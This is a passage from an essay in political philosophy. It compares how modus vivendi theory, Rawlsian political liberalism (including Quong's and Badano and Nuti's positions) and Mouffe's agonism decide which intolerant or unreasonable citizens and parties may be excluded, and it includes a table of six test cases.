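The philosopher Jonathan Quong gives the state more room to act than Rawls did. According to Pennanen, Quong counts people as unreasonable if they reject any one of three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation for mutual benefit, that citizens are free and equal, and that reasonable people will hold different doctrines. He also counts them as unreasonable if they accept all three but do not give them priority when deciding what to do. A man who believes in equality but regularly puts his nation's glory first would be unreasonable on this definition.

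Quong agrees that such people keep the general rights and benefits of citizenship, but he argues that those rights do not protect them when they pursue unreasonable objectives. His reasoning seems to have four steps:

1. Citizens have their rights because principles of fair cooperation between free and equal persons support those rights.
2. A right therefore protects a person's freedom only within a system that gives everyone else the same standing.
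3. Someone who acts in order to destroy that standing cannot appeal to a right whose justification depends on it.
4. No right covers the act, although the person keeps the same right for other purposes.

Suppose a religious group rents a hall every week. Its freedom of association protects its services, its choir and its charity dinners. If it uses the hall to plan how to drive a minority family out of town, that freedom gives it no defence. Its members keep their votes, their property and their right to a fair trial. On Quong's account, the state does not have to weigh a right to hold the planning meeting against the family's safety, because the group has no such right.

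The argument is convincing for intimidation, but ordinary law already forbids that. A harder case is one where the group uses the hall to campaign peacefully for a law that would take away the minority's vote. Its aim is plainly unreasonable, yet it can succeed only if many other citizens and their representatives agree. If no right protects the campaign, the state can reject the group's claim of right without showing that free institutions are in danger. The state may still have good reasons to leave the campaign alone, but the group would lose the protection that Rawls gave political speech. Officials would also have to judge the purpose of the meeting, since people may use the same hall, leaflets and speeches for reasonable and unreasonable ends.

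Quong has a separate argument for restricting conduct that a right would otherwise cover. He considers how real the threat to the liberal order is, and requires extremely compelling public reasons before the state interferes with basic rights. He thinks withdrawn communities such as the Amish pose no threat to that order, and unreasonable people who are active in politics are more of a threat. But he would allow the state to intervene in some illiberal schooling even where the threat is low, because the schooling may damage children's capacity for a sense of justice.

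Pennanen reports two worries Michele Bocchiola has raised about this approach: people may be unable to tell whether a threat is real, and a policy against beliefs that deny liberal values may also restrict harmless customs. Both worries are more serious for Quong than for Rawls, because Quong wants the state to act preventively. A government that acts before a constitutional crisis has much less evidence about which groups would have become dangerous, although waiting for the crisis may leave it too late to act.

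### Is the test circular?

For Rawls, political power is legitimate if all reasonable citizens could accept its basic principles. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objects that he counts people as reasonable only if they already accept the values behind those principles. This is like holding a referendum on a constitution and counting only the votes of people who believe in it. Mouffe makes the related charge that Rawls hides a political exclusion behind moral language.

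The definitions are circular, because reasonable people propose fair terms, and fair terms are ones that other reasonable people could accept. A political liberal can reply that the ideas of freedom and equality give both definitions some content, so the test still rules out slavery and religious persecution, for example, whatever any group of citizens believes. But anyone who replies this way concedes that Rawls put liberal values into the test from the start.

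Some political liberals try to give the unreasonable themselves a justification for their exclusion. Others offer a further reason for it, such as the value of civic friendship. Badano and Nuti reject both strategies. They think the ideal of building a system of cooperation justifiable to everyone who cares about justifying it to others is attractive in itself, and that the exclusion simply follows from it. They conclude that under any regime some groups will have to obey without receiving a justification.

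This answer openly gives up any claim to be neutral between liberals and their enemies. It will not satisfy someone who asks why the excluded should obey. In an example Pennanen borrows from Matt Sleat, people who want to cut a cake fairly can ignore the view of someone who wants the whole cake. Sleat agrees, but he does not see how this makes it legitimate to coerce that person into accepting the result.

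Quong thinks the rights and limits in a liberal society are still justifiable to unreasonable citizens, even though those citizens do not consent to them. Badano and Nuti's position is harsher but seems clearer. Liberals can offer a would-be persecutor excellent reasons to respect his neighbours, but these reasons all assume that his neighbours are his equals, which he denies. Bernard Williams thought that people who coerce others and claim it would be wrong to resist owe them a justification. Political liberals have to say either that a justification can succeed even though the persecutor rejects its basic premise, or that they may coerce him without one. Calling him unreasonable does not settle which is right.

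### Dogmatic and biased citizens

Erin Kelly and Lionel McPherson argue that Rawls confuses two failings. Someone may be politically unreasonable, because she will not cooperate on fair terms, or philosophically unreasonable, because she holds her beliefs dogmatically or against the evidence. They think that only political unreasonableness should put her outside the scope of toleration. Horton's Christian fundamentalist, for example, may deny the burdens of judgement by believing that her gay neighbour rejects the truth because sin has blinded him, not because the question is difficult. But if she supports his equal liberty, and would even if she had the votes to take it away, her explanation of his errors poses little threat to him.

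Martha Nussbaum similarly argues, according to Pennanen, that many citizens who respect one another hold doctrines that fail Rawls's theoretical standards, including major religions. A test that excludes such doctrines looks badly designed, since Rawls wanted believers and unbelievers to be able to support the same principles.

A political liberal could answer that people need only accept the political consequences of the burdens of judgement, whatever they think causes disagreement. This would include the fundamentalist, but Rawls had some reason to require more. Augustine also began by defending freedom of conscience on religious grounds, and later decided that the same grounds could justify force. Someone who thinks that her opponents are sincere and may never be persuaded has one more reason not to turn to force. Kelly and McPherson still seem right about whom to include, because a person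 who offers fair terms should not lose her standing because of what she might later conclude.

In *The Fact of Unreasonable Pluralism*, Aaron Ancell (2019) argues that political liberals usually assume that nearly all citizens of an ideal liberal society would be reasonable, and that this assumption violates their own constraints of realism. Rawls expected disagreement because people would think freely with ordinary human minds. But ordinary minds are also biased, and bias can lead sincere people to unreasonable conclusions. A man may believe in equal citizenship yet want to deny bail to members of one minority, because he remembers every crime he hears about from that group and forgets similar crimes by others.

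Badano and Nuti accept part of this. They think that even a well-ordered society will always include a minority of unreasonable citizens, and that most supporters of right-wing populism don't realize they are unreasonable. The theory can accommodate a minority much more easily than the widespread unreasonableness that worries Ancell. If half the population is unreasonable, a law justifiable to all reasonable citizens may be justifiable to only half of those who must obey it.

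Quong's view that public reason excludes unreasonable claims rather than unreasonable citizens helps somewhat. The man's opinion about bail would carry no weight in deciding whether the bail law is legitimate, but his objections to a tax or a housing law still could. The constituency of justification would then shrink on particular questions without losing everyone who has a prejudice. The view helps much less with stability, because the man can still vote for a party that shares his opinion about bail.

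### Intolerance without a doctrine

Rawls pictured pluralism mainly as a conflict between doctrines, modelled on the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Cíbik and Hardoš (2025), in *Fractured Pluralism*, argue that this picture was already misleading in his lifetime and is more so now. They cite research from the 1980s in which 65% of Americans favoured "expanding assistance to the poor", while 80% opposed more spending on "welfare". The two phrases mean almost the same thing, so people who derived their politics from a worked-out doctrine would presumably have given more consistent answers.

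Gaus points to Rawls's remark that most people do not see their doctrines as fully general and comprehensive, and argues that a single reasonable belief can give someone a fair objection to a law. If so, someone doesn't seem to need a whole doctrine to be unreasonable either. A person can, for example, want to take away his neighbours' rights without any theory of why they are inferior.

Cíbik and Hardoš go further and argue that people can act unreasonably without being unreasonable people. Their example is US politician Paul Ryan's 2014 remark about a "tailspin of culture" among men in inner cities. They interpret it as a coded appeal to racial resentment but allow that Ryan himself might be entirely reasonable. Politicians send mixed messages to win over different voters, and people repeat racist jokes or conspiracy theories that have little to do with their settled beliefs. Cíbik and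 Hardoš therefore want to judge particular acts and statements first.

Cíbik and Hardoš also criticise a 2018 paper by Badano and Nuti, who noted that the French far-right leader Marine Le Pen appealed to women's rights and rejected homophobia. Badano and Nuti hoped that such liberal elements might help to change her supporters' minds. Cíbik and Hardoš reply that far-right politicians use these appeals against Muslims and drop them when the subject changes. This is a good reason not to treat a politician's speeches as a consistent doctrine, but it does not show that her supporters are equally insincere. Some may have been attracted by principles that she does not hold.

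Judging acts lets people object to what a speaker said without first discovering his whole outlook, and it doesn't make him a permanent outsider for one remark. It also fits Rawls's view that how far people tolerate unreasonable doctrines should depend on which actions justice permits. But a coded remark is often ambiguous, and the people most eager to decode it may be the speaker's political rivals. This is a much more serious problem if they can punish him than if they can only answer him.

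Rawls would also worry that a consensus based on intuitions could shift easily. Cíbik and Hardoš suggest that such a consensus may be stable if most people in public life respect toleration and equal standing, and promptly challenge those who do not. They consider this already more than a modus vivendi.

### What the oppressed owe

Critics of Rawls argue that he asks too much of groups that have long suffered injustice, since it is easier to be civil when others treat you fairly. These groups have every right to be uncooperative, the critics say, and disruption, even violence, may be their only chance of changing anything. If the theory counts such people as unreasonable, it excludes them for resisting those who denied them fair terms.

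Badano and Nuti's reply relies on the condition that reasonable people keep fair terms if others do. They argue that Rawls valued this reciprocity because anyone who follows public reason while others ignore it may have to sacrifice her most important interests. Severe injustice is evidence that she faces this risk, and it releases her from the duty of civility. They judge which injustices are severe by the features that all reasonable conceptions of justice share. These conceptions guarantee basic rights and opportunities, give them special priority, and ensure that everyone has adequate means to use them.

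Suppose a state denies a minority the vote, and its members respond by blocking roads and refusing to debate with officials. They have abandoned civility but may still want equal rights for everyone, including the officials. If they do, Badano and Nuti would count them as reasonable. Badano and Nuti hold that disruption and violence can be reasonable under certain conditions, though moral limits still apply to both. If the same people fought to take the vote away from another group, their own oppression would not excuse them.

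The distinction answers most of the objection, because it concerns people's aims as well as their methods. It is harder to apply to someone who both suffers injustice and supports it. An unemployed man may lack adequate means to use his freedoms, which could count as a severe injustice, and may also vote for a party that promises to take rights away from immigrants. Badano and Nuti want other citizens to address his legitimate grievances, but they reject the view that poverty leaves people like him no real choice about whom to support. They think his circumstances may release him from civility but cannot justify his support for the party's exclusionary programme.

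## Agonism: those who reject the shared rules of conflict

Modus vivendi theorists and political liberals both look for terms that would let people stop fighting over the basic structure of their society. Agonists, named after the Greek word for a contest, expect that fight to continue and think it makes democracy healthier. They still need a rule for people who want to end the contest by removing their opponents from it.

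### From enemies to adversaries

In the interview *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, Chantal Mouffe borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's idea that identities get their meaning from contrasts, as "mother" means something only in relation to words like "father" and "daughter". She argues that political groups also define themselves by contrast, so there is no "us" without a "them". The contrast may be harmless, but people can always come to see "them" as a threat to be destroyed. Her example is Yugoslavia, which broke apart just when Francis Fukuyama was presenting liberal democracy as the only possible model. Liberal theorists blamed the remnants of communism or the peculiarities of the Balkans. Mouffe thinks they could not admit that the same thing might happen anywhere.

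Mouffe's second premise is that some political conflicts have no rational solution. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) traces this to the plurality of values. Two people may agree on every fact about an inheritance tax and still disagree about the tax, because one cares more about freedom and the other about equality. They can compromise, but Mouffe regards compromises as temporary respites. If one of them adopts the other's view, she thinks the change is more like a conversion than like losing an argument.

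The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, drew an authoritarian conclusion from similar premises in the 1920s. He defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy, and inferred that people divided in this way could not share a pluralist democracy. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who bases democracy on reasoned agreement, defends pluralism but leaves no place for conflicts that reason cannot settle. Mouffe points out that the two men agree that a society cannot have both pluralism and permanent antagonism.

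Mouffe thinks people who want to defeat each other's ideas can still meet as adversaries rather than enemies. She calls the struggle between adversaries agonism, and she thinks the aim of democratic politics is to turn enemies into adversaries. Socialists and free-marketeers can be adversaries because they want different kinds of society, whereas two parties that offer different managers for the same economic policy are only competing for office.

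### What adversaries have to share

Adversaries can respect each other's right to take part only if they share the conflictual consensus on liberty and equality. Mouffe also expects them to give their allegiance to the institutions that embody these principles.

Mouffe doesn't expect argument to produce this allegiance. She follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that people can follow a procedure only if they already share practices that give it meaning. People become democrats by living among institutions and groups that make democratic values part of who they are, and by having real political alternatives to feel strongly about. Someone outside the consensus is therefore unlikely to accept it through reasoning, but may come to share it if a democratic movement gives him a sense of belonging. Mouffe relies on political contests that people want to join, while Rawls hoped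 that the benefits of a just constitution would win over his intolerant sect.

Some people will reject the conflictual consensus. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe says that the category of enemy still applies to them and that they cannot take part in the agonistic struggle. She says the question of where pluralism ends is unavoidable.

Her account of what adversaries may dispute makes that question harder. In the interview, she says they will disagree about what freedom is, what equality is and who "all" refers to. Some disputes about who is included, such as whether sixteen-year-olds or foreign residents should vote, are ordinary democratic politics. But a party that wants equal rights only for people of one ethnic origin could also say it accepts equality and merely has its own view of who "all" are. If that interpretation is legitimate, the party is an adversary. If it is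 not, the consensus must already include some answer about who counts, and Mouffe has to say what it is.

### An exclusion that admits to being political

Mouffe insists that wherever a society sets its limits, it should present them as political, not as requirements of morality or reason. Suppose a parliament bars a party that would make the members of one religion second-class citizens. It could say that no rational or reasonable person could support such a programme. Mouffe would want it to say that the country has committed itself to a certain understanding of equality, that this party would destroy it, and that the majority is using its power to prevent that.

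The party loses its place on the ballot under either explanation, but the second changes what others can demand of the majority. Members of parliament have to take responsibility for the decision and cannot attribute it to a general principle. They also have to accept challenges to the line they drew, because it reflects who won earlier struggles and could have been drawn elsewhere. They need not believe that everyone who voted for the party is stupid or wicked.

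A Rawlsian can reply that a decision may be an exercise of power and also be morally right. The legislators who abolished slavery used power against slaveholders and had an excellent moral reason to do so. Mouffe seems to need a moral reason as well, since a racist could also admit that the line he draws is political and ask why hers is better. She says she would defend her conception of politics pragmatically, by showing that it helps people understand more than Habermas's does, and would never claim that it is the true one. This is a sensible way to defend a theory of how politics works, but it offers much less to a minority that wants to know why nobody should persecute it.

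White (2022), in *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice*, makes a related criticism of the version of agonism that Mouffe built from Schmitt. He thinks it lets the struggle between friend and enemy override appeals to democratic norms, and he wants agonists to give a central place to people's moral equality. The criticism is strongest where the enemies of equality win. If power alone explains where the line runs, a fascist government that redraws it has only done what its predecessors did. Mouffe's commitment to liberty and equality would lead her to condemn that government, but her explanation of the line gives her no basis for doing so.

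She is more convincing about how people behave once they have drawn a line. Those who think their limits follow from reason itself have little motive to check whether they have shut out someone who was only inconvenient. Badano and Nuti defend Rawls, but they come close to the candour she asks for when they accept that some people will have to obey without a justification. Their main disagreement with her is that they think the ideal behind this exclusion is morally right.

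### Far-right parties and their voters

Mouffe's views on exclusion have attracted most attention where they concern the far right. In the years around 2000, Tony Blair and the sociologist Anthony Giddens promoted a "Third Way" that was supposed to have overcome the opposition between left and right. In *On the Political*, Mouffe (2005) argued that making consensus the aim of democratic politics was mistaken and dangerous. She expected conflict to continue in a different form. If the main parties no longer offered a real choice, someone else would offer discontented voters an ethnic conflict instead. At the time, right-wing populism in Europe was largely limited to Jean-Marie Le Pen in France, Jörg Haider in Austria and the Vlaams Blok in Belgium. Mouffe thinks later events proved her right. She blames social-democratic parties for siding with the winners of globalisation and leaving its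 losers to the far right.

Mouffe (2002) also complained, in *Politics and Passions*, that people were learning to think in terms of right and wrong instead of right and left, and were condemning anyone outside the centrist consensus as evil. In the interview she gives three reasons for considering this a mistake. First, people who call a right-wing populist party the return of fascism treat its rise as a natural event and stop asking why it has grown. Second, they make an agonistic relationship impossible, because anyone who sees an opponent as evil will want to eradicate him rather than argue with him. Third, they assume that the party's voters are racist or homophobic by nature, whereas Mouffe thinks political identities are made and so can be remade.

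Mouffe's main illustration is a memoir by the French writer Didier Eribon. He came from a poor working-class family near Reims that had always voted Communist, and he stayed away for thirty years because the community did not accept him as a gay man. When he returned, the whole family was voting for the National Front. Eribon concluded that the left had abandoned them and that only the National Front still claimed to speak for them. Mouffe sees "a genuinely democratic nucleus" in many such voters' demands, because they want a say. She credits the left-wing party La France Insoumise with responding to this in 2017. It talked to voters in National Front strongholds, told them that neoliberalism, not immigrants, had caused their problems, and won in several of those places. Some on the traditional far left attacked it for talking to "fascists".

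This evidence is weak. A family's history shows only that such a change of allegiance can happen, and a party may win a district for many reasons besides its willingness to talk. Mouffe's explanation also combines two possible causes, neglect and condemnation, that could operate separately. If social democrats lost these voters by neglecting their interests, the voters might have left even if nobody had called them fascists. Studies of what happens when other parties isolate the far right are a better test of her claim about condemnation.

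Mouffe wants the left to engage with far-right voters to change their allegiance, and to answer their wish for a voice without accepting that immigrants are to blame for their lack of one. This differs from appeasement, though the two are easy to confuse. A centre party would be appeasing these voters if it copied anti-immigrant policies to win them back. Mouffe accepts that some of the voters really are racist or homophobic, and she still counts people who reject the conflictual consensus as enemies.

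The status of the parties themselves is less clear. Mouffe warns that calling right-wing populists fascists destroys the chance of an agonistic relationship with them, which suggests that they can be adversaries. Yet she also says that right-wing populism generally limits "us" to nationals and makes immigrants "them". An immigrant may reasonably ask how it helps him if his neighbours treat the party as an adversary with a right to take part, when the party may treat him as an enemy without that right.

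### Bounded and unbounded agonism

Other agonists set the limit elsewhere or refuse to set one. In a Leiden University master's thesis, *The Limits of Political Contestation and Plurality*, Wrocławski (2018) distinguishes bounded from unbounded agonism. Bounded agonists exempt some conditions of democratic conflict from challenge, while unbounded agonists leave everything open to challenge. Wrocławski counts Mouffe, James Tully and Bonnie Honig as bounded, and Jacques Rancière, Alain Badiou and Sheldon Wolin as unbounded.

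For Rancière, every state is an oligarchy, and democracy is people acting together to resist the state's attempts to monopolise public life. They struggle over the rules as well as within them. The philosopher Christa Davis Acampora, whom Wrocławski quotes, accepts the implication that anyone truly committed to agonism "must be willing to risk a democratic order in the process".

On this view, nobody can exclude a movement merely because it breaks the established rules. This protects people who rebel against unjust rules, but it also leaves democrats without an argument for stopping a movement that breaks the rules to install a dictator. Rancière could deny that such a movement is democratic, since he thinks democracy rests on equality, though that would not settle what anyone may do about it.

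Tully, a Canadian philosopher, sets much tighter limits. According to Wrocławski, he thinks citizens are free when they can challenge the power they live under, and he expects them to do so through dialogue. They must make demands that others can understand in light of the community's current shared values, and grant others the right to make demands in return. Those who won't respect these conditions lose their place in the dialogue. Any value can eventually be challenged, but some must stay fixed while people argue about the rest. A linguistic minority can appeal to equal citizenship when it asks for schools in its own language, and another group may later question what equal citizenship means. Those who lose an argument have a reason to accept the result because they can reopen it.

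Wrocławski finds Tully's conditions too restrictive, and he has a point about intelligibility. When campaigners first asked for same-sex marriage, many people thought the phrase made no sense, although the campaigners were asking for nothing they would have denied to others. A persecutor's demand may be easy to understand, as when a man wants the state to close every church but his own. Reciprocity is therefore the condition that excludes the intolerant, and Tully could relax the intelligibility condition without accepting the persecutor's demand.

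Honig, an American political theorist, is more concerned about the people a settlement leaves out. She holds that every political order, however generous it tries to be, produces "remainders", people and claims that do not fit its categories. She wants citizens to notice these people and let them contest the order that excluded them. Wrocławski adds that people who can take part in the contest have less reason to attack it violently. This is a good argument for admitting a group that wants equal treatment, but it works less well for someone who objects that the order treats other people as his equals, because letting him speak does not give him what he wants.

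Honig has also written about a form of exclusion unrelated to intolerance. *Agonism and Institutionalism* (2018) cites her discussion of ostracism in ancient Greece, where cities expelled dominant citizens to keep the contest open. In Athens the expulsion lasted ten years, and the exile kept his property. Even an entirely tolerant citizen could be expelled if he was too powerful for others to compete with. In the bargaining example, A and B could leave C out because it was too weak to matter. Ostracism addresses the opposite problem of a participant who is too strong, much as presidential term limits do today.

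The American theorist William Connolly asks more of people's attitudes than Mouffe does. He thinks people are tempted to secure their own identity by treating those who differ from them as bad or inferior. He recommends that they resist this through agonistic respect, in which opponents keep their deepest convictions but acknowledge that others can contest them. A Catholic and an atheist could fight over abortion law in this spirit for decades. A fundamentalist cannot join them, because he thinks treating the truth as contestable would betray it. Agonistic respect has to be mutual, so it fails with the people who most need restraining.

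Connolly's standard would also exclude some people who threaten nobody. Horton's Christian fundamentalist might support her gay neighbour's equal liberty while denying that her own beliefs are open to doubt. She would fail Connolly's test, much as she fails Rawls's requirement to accept the burdens of judgement. She could pass Mouffe's test, which requires her to accept her neighbour's right to take part, whatever her attitude to her own faith.

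Paxton, in *Agonistic Democracy*, groups Connolly and Tully together as "inclusive" agonists and calls Mouffe's version "adversarial". Mouffe thinks Connolly and Honig are too optimistic, because their theories allow that politics might one day coincide completely with ethics. Wagle (2021), in *The Arts and Responsibilities of Political Imagination*, shares much of Connolly's view of identity but argues that his pluralism fails to confront racial power and domination. This is a real difficulty for agonistic respect, because if one group dominates another, asking each to respect the other's convictions may leave the domination in place. White thinks democratic norms have more influence in Connolly's and Honig's theories than in Mouffe's, but he wants a fuller account of equality from them too.

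### Rawls's consensus under another name?

Mouffe requires adversaries to accept liberty and equality, which can make her theory look like a more combative version of Rawls's. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe’s Agonistic Project*, asks why people who supposedly cannot reach a rational consensus should be able to agree on these two principles. He answers that a conflictual consensus is much thinner than a rational one. It commits people to liberty and equality without fixing what the principles mean or how to put them into practice, so liberals, conservatives and radical democrats can all accept it. He compares them to chess players who accept the same rules but have different ideas about strategy.

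The chess comparison weakens his argument. Chess players can disagree about openings because they agree on exactly how a bishop moves. Mouffe's adversaries disagree about what the rules mean, which is more like disputing whether the bishop may jump over other pieces. The players need an umpire or an earlier agreement to settle that before they can continue.

Rawls's consensus also allows more disagreement than the contrast suggests. In his later work, he expected citizens to support a range of liberal conceptions of justice, which differ about equality but all give priority to certain basic rights. Mouffe does not require that priority, so she can accept as an adversary a radical democrat who would sometimes put the will of the people above an individual right. She also expects shared practices and passions to keep people loyal more than their own moral reasons do.

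The objection is therefore right that both theories exclude someone who openly denies that others are his equals, but wrong to suggest that the theories don't otherwise differ. Mouffe's consensus is thinner, which also makes it hard to apply. The less the principles of liberty and equality specify, the more easily an opponent of equality can present himself as just another interpreter of it. In *On the limits of the political*, Aytac objects that Mouffe's pluralism is too permissive. Wrocławski argues that some part of the meaning of democratic citizenship must be beyond dispute, and that this part should be small and precise. He would include the existence of a supreme authority and the community's democratic and plural character.

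Mouffe could accept a fixed core of this kind if everyone acknowledged that it was a political decision and could change. In practice, her citizens would then defend a short list of principles against people who reject them, much as Rawls's do. Her citizens would still disagree with Rawls about whether the list has a moral justification that holds regardless of who is in power.

### Who names the enemy, and what follows

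Mouffe says a great deal about turning enemies into adversaries but very little about what to do with those who remain enemies. Jones reports that Mouffe suggested in a 2011 lecture at the University of Kent that people who do not accept liberty and equality ought to be excluded. He points out that this could mean excluding their views while leaving them all the rights of citizens, or it could mean taking away their rights. Jones found no answer in her academic writing. The first policy would be close to Rawls's, and the second would go further than most forms of militant democracy, which act against parties and movements, not private belief.

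The political theorist Monique Deveaux, whom Jones quotes, thinks agonists have generally neglected citizens who refuse to cooperate. She mentions a community that has decided to live apart and an ethnic group whose only goal is secession, and she suggests that such cases call for special measures to compel agreement. But neither group is necessarily an enemy in Mouffe's sense. Secessionists may believe in liberty and equality and want to practise them in a state of their own. They reject membership of this particular "us", which Mouffe's test does not cover.

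Jones argues that a democracy needs only the vast majority of its citizens to accept its principles. The Amish and Mennonites in the United States show that small communities can stay apart without endangering anyone. Under his rule, the state may have grounds to act only when so many people reject those principles that they undermine social stability. Like Rawls's condition for restricting the intolerant sect, this rule has the merit of sparing harmless people. However, the number of people who reject the principles is a poor measure of danger, since a few people with explosives threaten a democracy more than thousands who want to farm in peace.

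Even a good rule needs someone to apply it. Wrocławski argues that somebody must be entitled to say when a supposed interpretation of equality no longer counts as one, and he wants a state with that authority. Mouffe could fairly reply that politics can never provide a neutral judge. A constitutional court might decide, but the winners of earlier political contests would have chosen its judges.

The reply explains why she names no judge, but it also shows how a government could misuse her vocabulary. A ruler in Mubarak's position could say that his critics had rejected the conflictual consensus. Her safeguard is that the line stays open to challenge. This does little to protect the critics if enemies lose the right to speak, publish and organise, because they could then no longer challenge the decision that made them enemies. Others might challenge it for them, but they would risk being declared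 enemies too.

So Mouffe has a reason within her own theory to prefer mild forms of exclusion. If a line is legitimate only while people can contest it, those outside it need enough freedom to argue that it is in the wrong place. A democracy could, for example, bar a party from government but leave its members free to publish and demonstrate. This does not fit easily with her definitions, because the right to defend one's ideas is what distinguishes an adversary from an enemy, and an enemy who kept that right in full would in effect be an adversary.

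## Six cases judged by each theory

Modus vivendi theorists, political liberals and agonists would all stop somewho bombs his opponents' meetings. They disagree much more about people who are intolerant but peaceful, dangerous but willing to settle, or disruptive for a good cause. Six cases show these disagreements, and three of the cases have clear historical examples.

The Old Order Amish in the United States are a withdrawn religious community that denies women equal standing. They ordain only men and expect wives to defer to their husbands, but they do not seek power over outsiders.

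Israel's Kach party took part in elections while promising to end a minority's rights. Its founder, Meir Kahane, won a seat in parliament in 1984 and proposed laws to strip non-Jews of citizenship and ban marriage between Jews and non-Jews. Some of Kach's supporters were violent, so it is not a pure example of a law-abiding party.

The Angolan rebel movement UNITA behaved much like an armed group that keeps a truce only while it must. It made peace with the government in 1991, lost an election in 1992, rejected the result and went back to war.

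The other three cases are a tolerant minority with no power to disrupt anything, an oppressed group that breaks the rules of civility to win equal rights, and a man with no political doctrine who thinks his opponents should not be allowed to speak. In the table, a dagger (†) marks a verdict that applies a theory to a case its authors did not discuss in these terms. Most of the modus vivendi verdicts have a dagger. Horton might refuse to give verdicts at all, since he wants to interpret politics more than to prescribe.

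| Case | Modus vivendi | Political liberalism | Agonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn religious community | Inside, because it keeps the peace † | Tolerated, though the state may regulate its schooling | Outside the contest by choice, but not an enemy † |
| Law-abiding party that would end minority rights | Inside until it breaks the settlement † | Unreasonable; Rawls lets it campaign, while Quong says no right protects its aim | An enemy if it openly rejects equality † |
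| Armed movement that keeps a truce only while it must | Inside for Gaus; outside for Horton if the truce rests on serious threats † | Outside, though a truce may be worth having † | An enemy until it accepts its opponents' right to take part † |
| Tolerant minority without power | No secure place without an added moral minimum † | Fully inside | An adversary, but likely to keep losing † |
| Oppressed group that breaks civility | Inside if it stops short of rebellion † | Inside | An adversary † |
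| Man with no doctrine who would silence opponents | Inside unless his conduct rejects the political order † | His demand carries no weight, but he keeps his rights † | Fails Mouffe's test for an adversary † |

### The withdrawn community

For Horton, people can show by their behaviour that they accept a settlement. A community that pays its taxes and keeps the peace is therefore part of the settlement, whatever its elders think of the constitution. But the settlement is between the community and everyone else, and a woman who objects to her place in the community is not a separate party to it. McCabe would give her some protection. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Modus Vivendi Liberalism* quotes him describing the theory as a commitment to "minimal moral universalism", which includes core human rights. Those rights should stop the elders from beating her or locking her in, but they probably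 would not entitle her to become a minister.

Political liberals would judge the community by which kind of equality it denies. Rawls thought that churches need not be run democratically, so a Catholic may support equal citizenship and still think that only men can be priests. But the state must protect church members' rights as citizens, including their freedom to leave. A man may therefore be reasonable if he thinks women should not be clergy, but not if he thinks they should not vote. Quong would leave both men alone if they stay out of politics, except perhaps over their children's schooling.

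Even when liberals leave people alone, they still have to decide what to say to them. In *When God Commands Disobedience* (2014), Matthew Clayton and David Stevens argue that political liberals must sometimes tell believers that they have misunderstood their own religion. The believers they have in mind reject fair cooperation between free and equal citizens because they think God commands otherwise, and some would use violence. Telling a man that the state's law is fair does little good if he believes God's law outranks it, so he needs a reason to think that God does not want what he supposes.

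A politician who offers him such a reason faces a dilemma, which Clayton and Stevens illustrate with three citizens. Ian wants the state to enforce God's commands. Donald also believes in divine commands but thinks they include freedom of faith. Richard rejects the idea of divine commands and supports democracy on other grounds. If the politician tells Ian that morality does not come from God's commands, she alienates Donald. If she tells Ian that he has misread the commands, she alienates Richard. She could say only that if God commands anything, he commands toleration, but Ian may then suspect that she is using his faith for her own ends. Clayton and Stevens would leave the religious argument to reasonable citizens who share Ian's faith. An example is the Muslim scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who interprets Islamic law as compatible with constitutional democracy.

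Baldwin Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, replies that politicians can argue from a faith they do not hold if they say so openly and are willing to change their own minds. His example is a 2015 speech by Bernie Sanders, a secular Jew, at the evangelical Liberty University. Sanders quoted the Bible against economic inequality, and some students praised his sincerity or came to support him. The speech is weak evidence for Wong's claim because Sanders was not asking his audience to give up an unreasonable belief. A student who opposes redistribution may still regard the poor as equal citizens.

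In *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, Stevens and Clayton accept that an outsider can be sincere but doubt that believers will see her that way. Believers may think she is biased, arrogant for explaining their own religion to them, or too ignorant of it to be worth hearing. Stevens and Clayton treat the choice between insiders and outsiders as an empirical question, but neither they nor Wong have much data on it.

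Stevens and Clayton's proposal fits a withdrawn community less well than it fits Ian. Their two main reasons for trying to persuade unreasonable believers are that the believers' own lives as citizens would go better and that persuasion can prevent harm to others. The risk to others is small if the community leaves outsiders alone, although the women inside it may need protection. The best persuaders would be members who already believe in women's equality, but the Amish shun baptised members who defy the church. Stevens and Clayton allow that outsiders may do better where insiders would suffer greatly for speaking, which may usually be the case in withdrawn communities.

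Mouffe's categories are of little use here, because adversaries and enemies both struggle over how to run a society, and the community wants no part in that. Honig's agonism is more relevant, because she looks for the people an order leaves out, and the community has an order of its own. A follower of Honig would probably care more about whether the community's women can challenge the elders than about whether the elders respect the constitution.

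### Intolerant aims and peaceful means

A modus vivendi theorist has little to say against a party like Kach before it wins power. Horton thinks that accepting a settlement generally means working within its limits, even when the aim is to change them, and a party that campaigns legally is doing that. If the settlement guarantees the minority's rights, as a constitution written after a civil war might, the party is announcing that it will break the settlement when it can, but it has not yet done so. Once in power, it might hold the minority down by force alone. Horton would then deny that the two sides had a modus vivendi, but that judgment would come too late to protect the minority.

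Political liberals can condemn the party's aim from the start. Rawls would still let the party campaign except in a constitutional emergency. Quong is stricter. In the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he says that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march in the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares such a right to a right to steal from people because their interests do not matter. The comparison is weak because a marcher, unlike a thief, has to persuade others before anyone loses a right.

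Mouffe's theory may treat the party more harshly than Rawls's does, despite agonists' reputation for openness. Kahane said openly that a Jewish state and Western democracy were incompatible, so it would be hard to argue that he merely interpreted equality differently. Under Mouffe's theory, he would be an enemy, with no place in the agonistic struggle. A more careful politician could present the same programme as a view about who counts as equal, and the minority would be in just as much danger.

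The man who wants to silence his opponents has no programme and no theory of why they are inferior, and he may think of himself as a good democrat. Rawls's account of clashing doctrines does not describe him well, but a political liberal can judge his demand without labelling him, as Cíbik and Hardoš recommend. His wish to silence others would carry no weight in deciding whether a speech law is legitimate. Mouffe's theory does not require him to have a doctrine either, since he denies his opponents the right that adversaries grant each other.

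On Horton's account, he would be inside the settlement even if he broke the law, because ordinary criminality does not usually involve denying that the political order is legitimate. A man who shouts down a meeting and then accepts his fine is still inside it. The policy under all three theories would probably be much the same here, which is to let him say what he likes, answer him, and remove him if he stops others from speaking.

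### Too much power or too little

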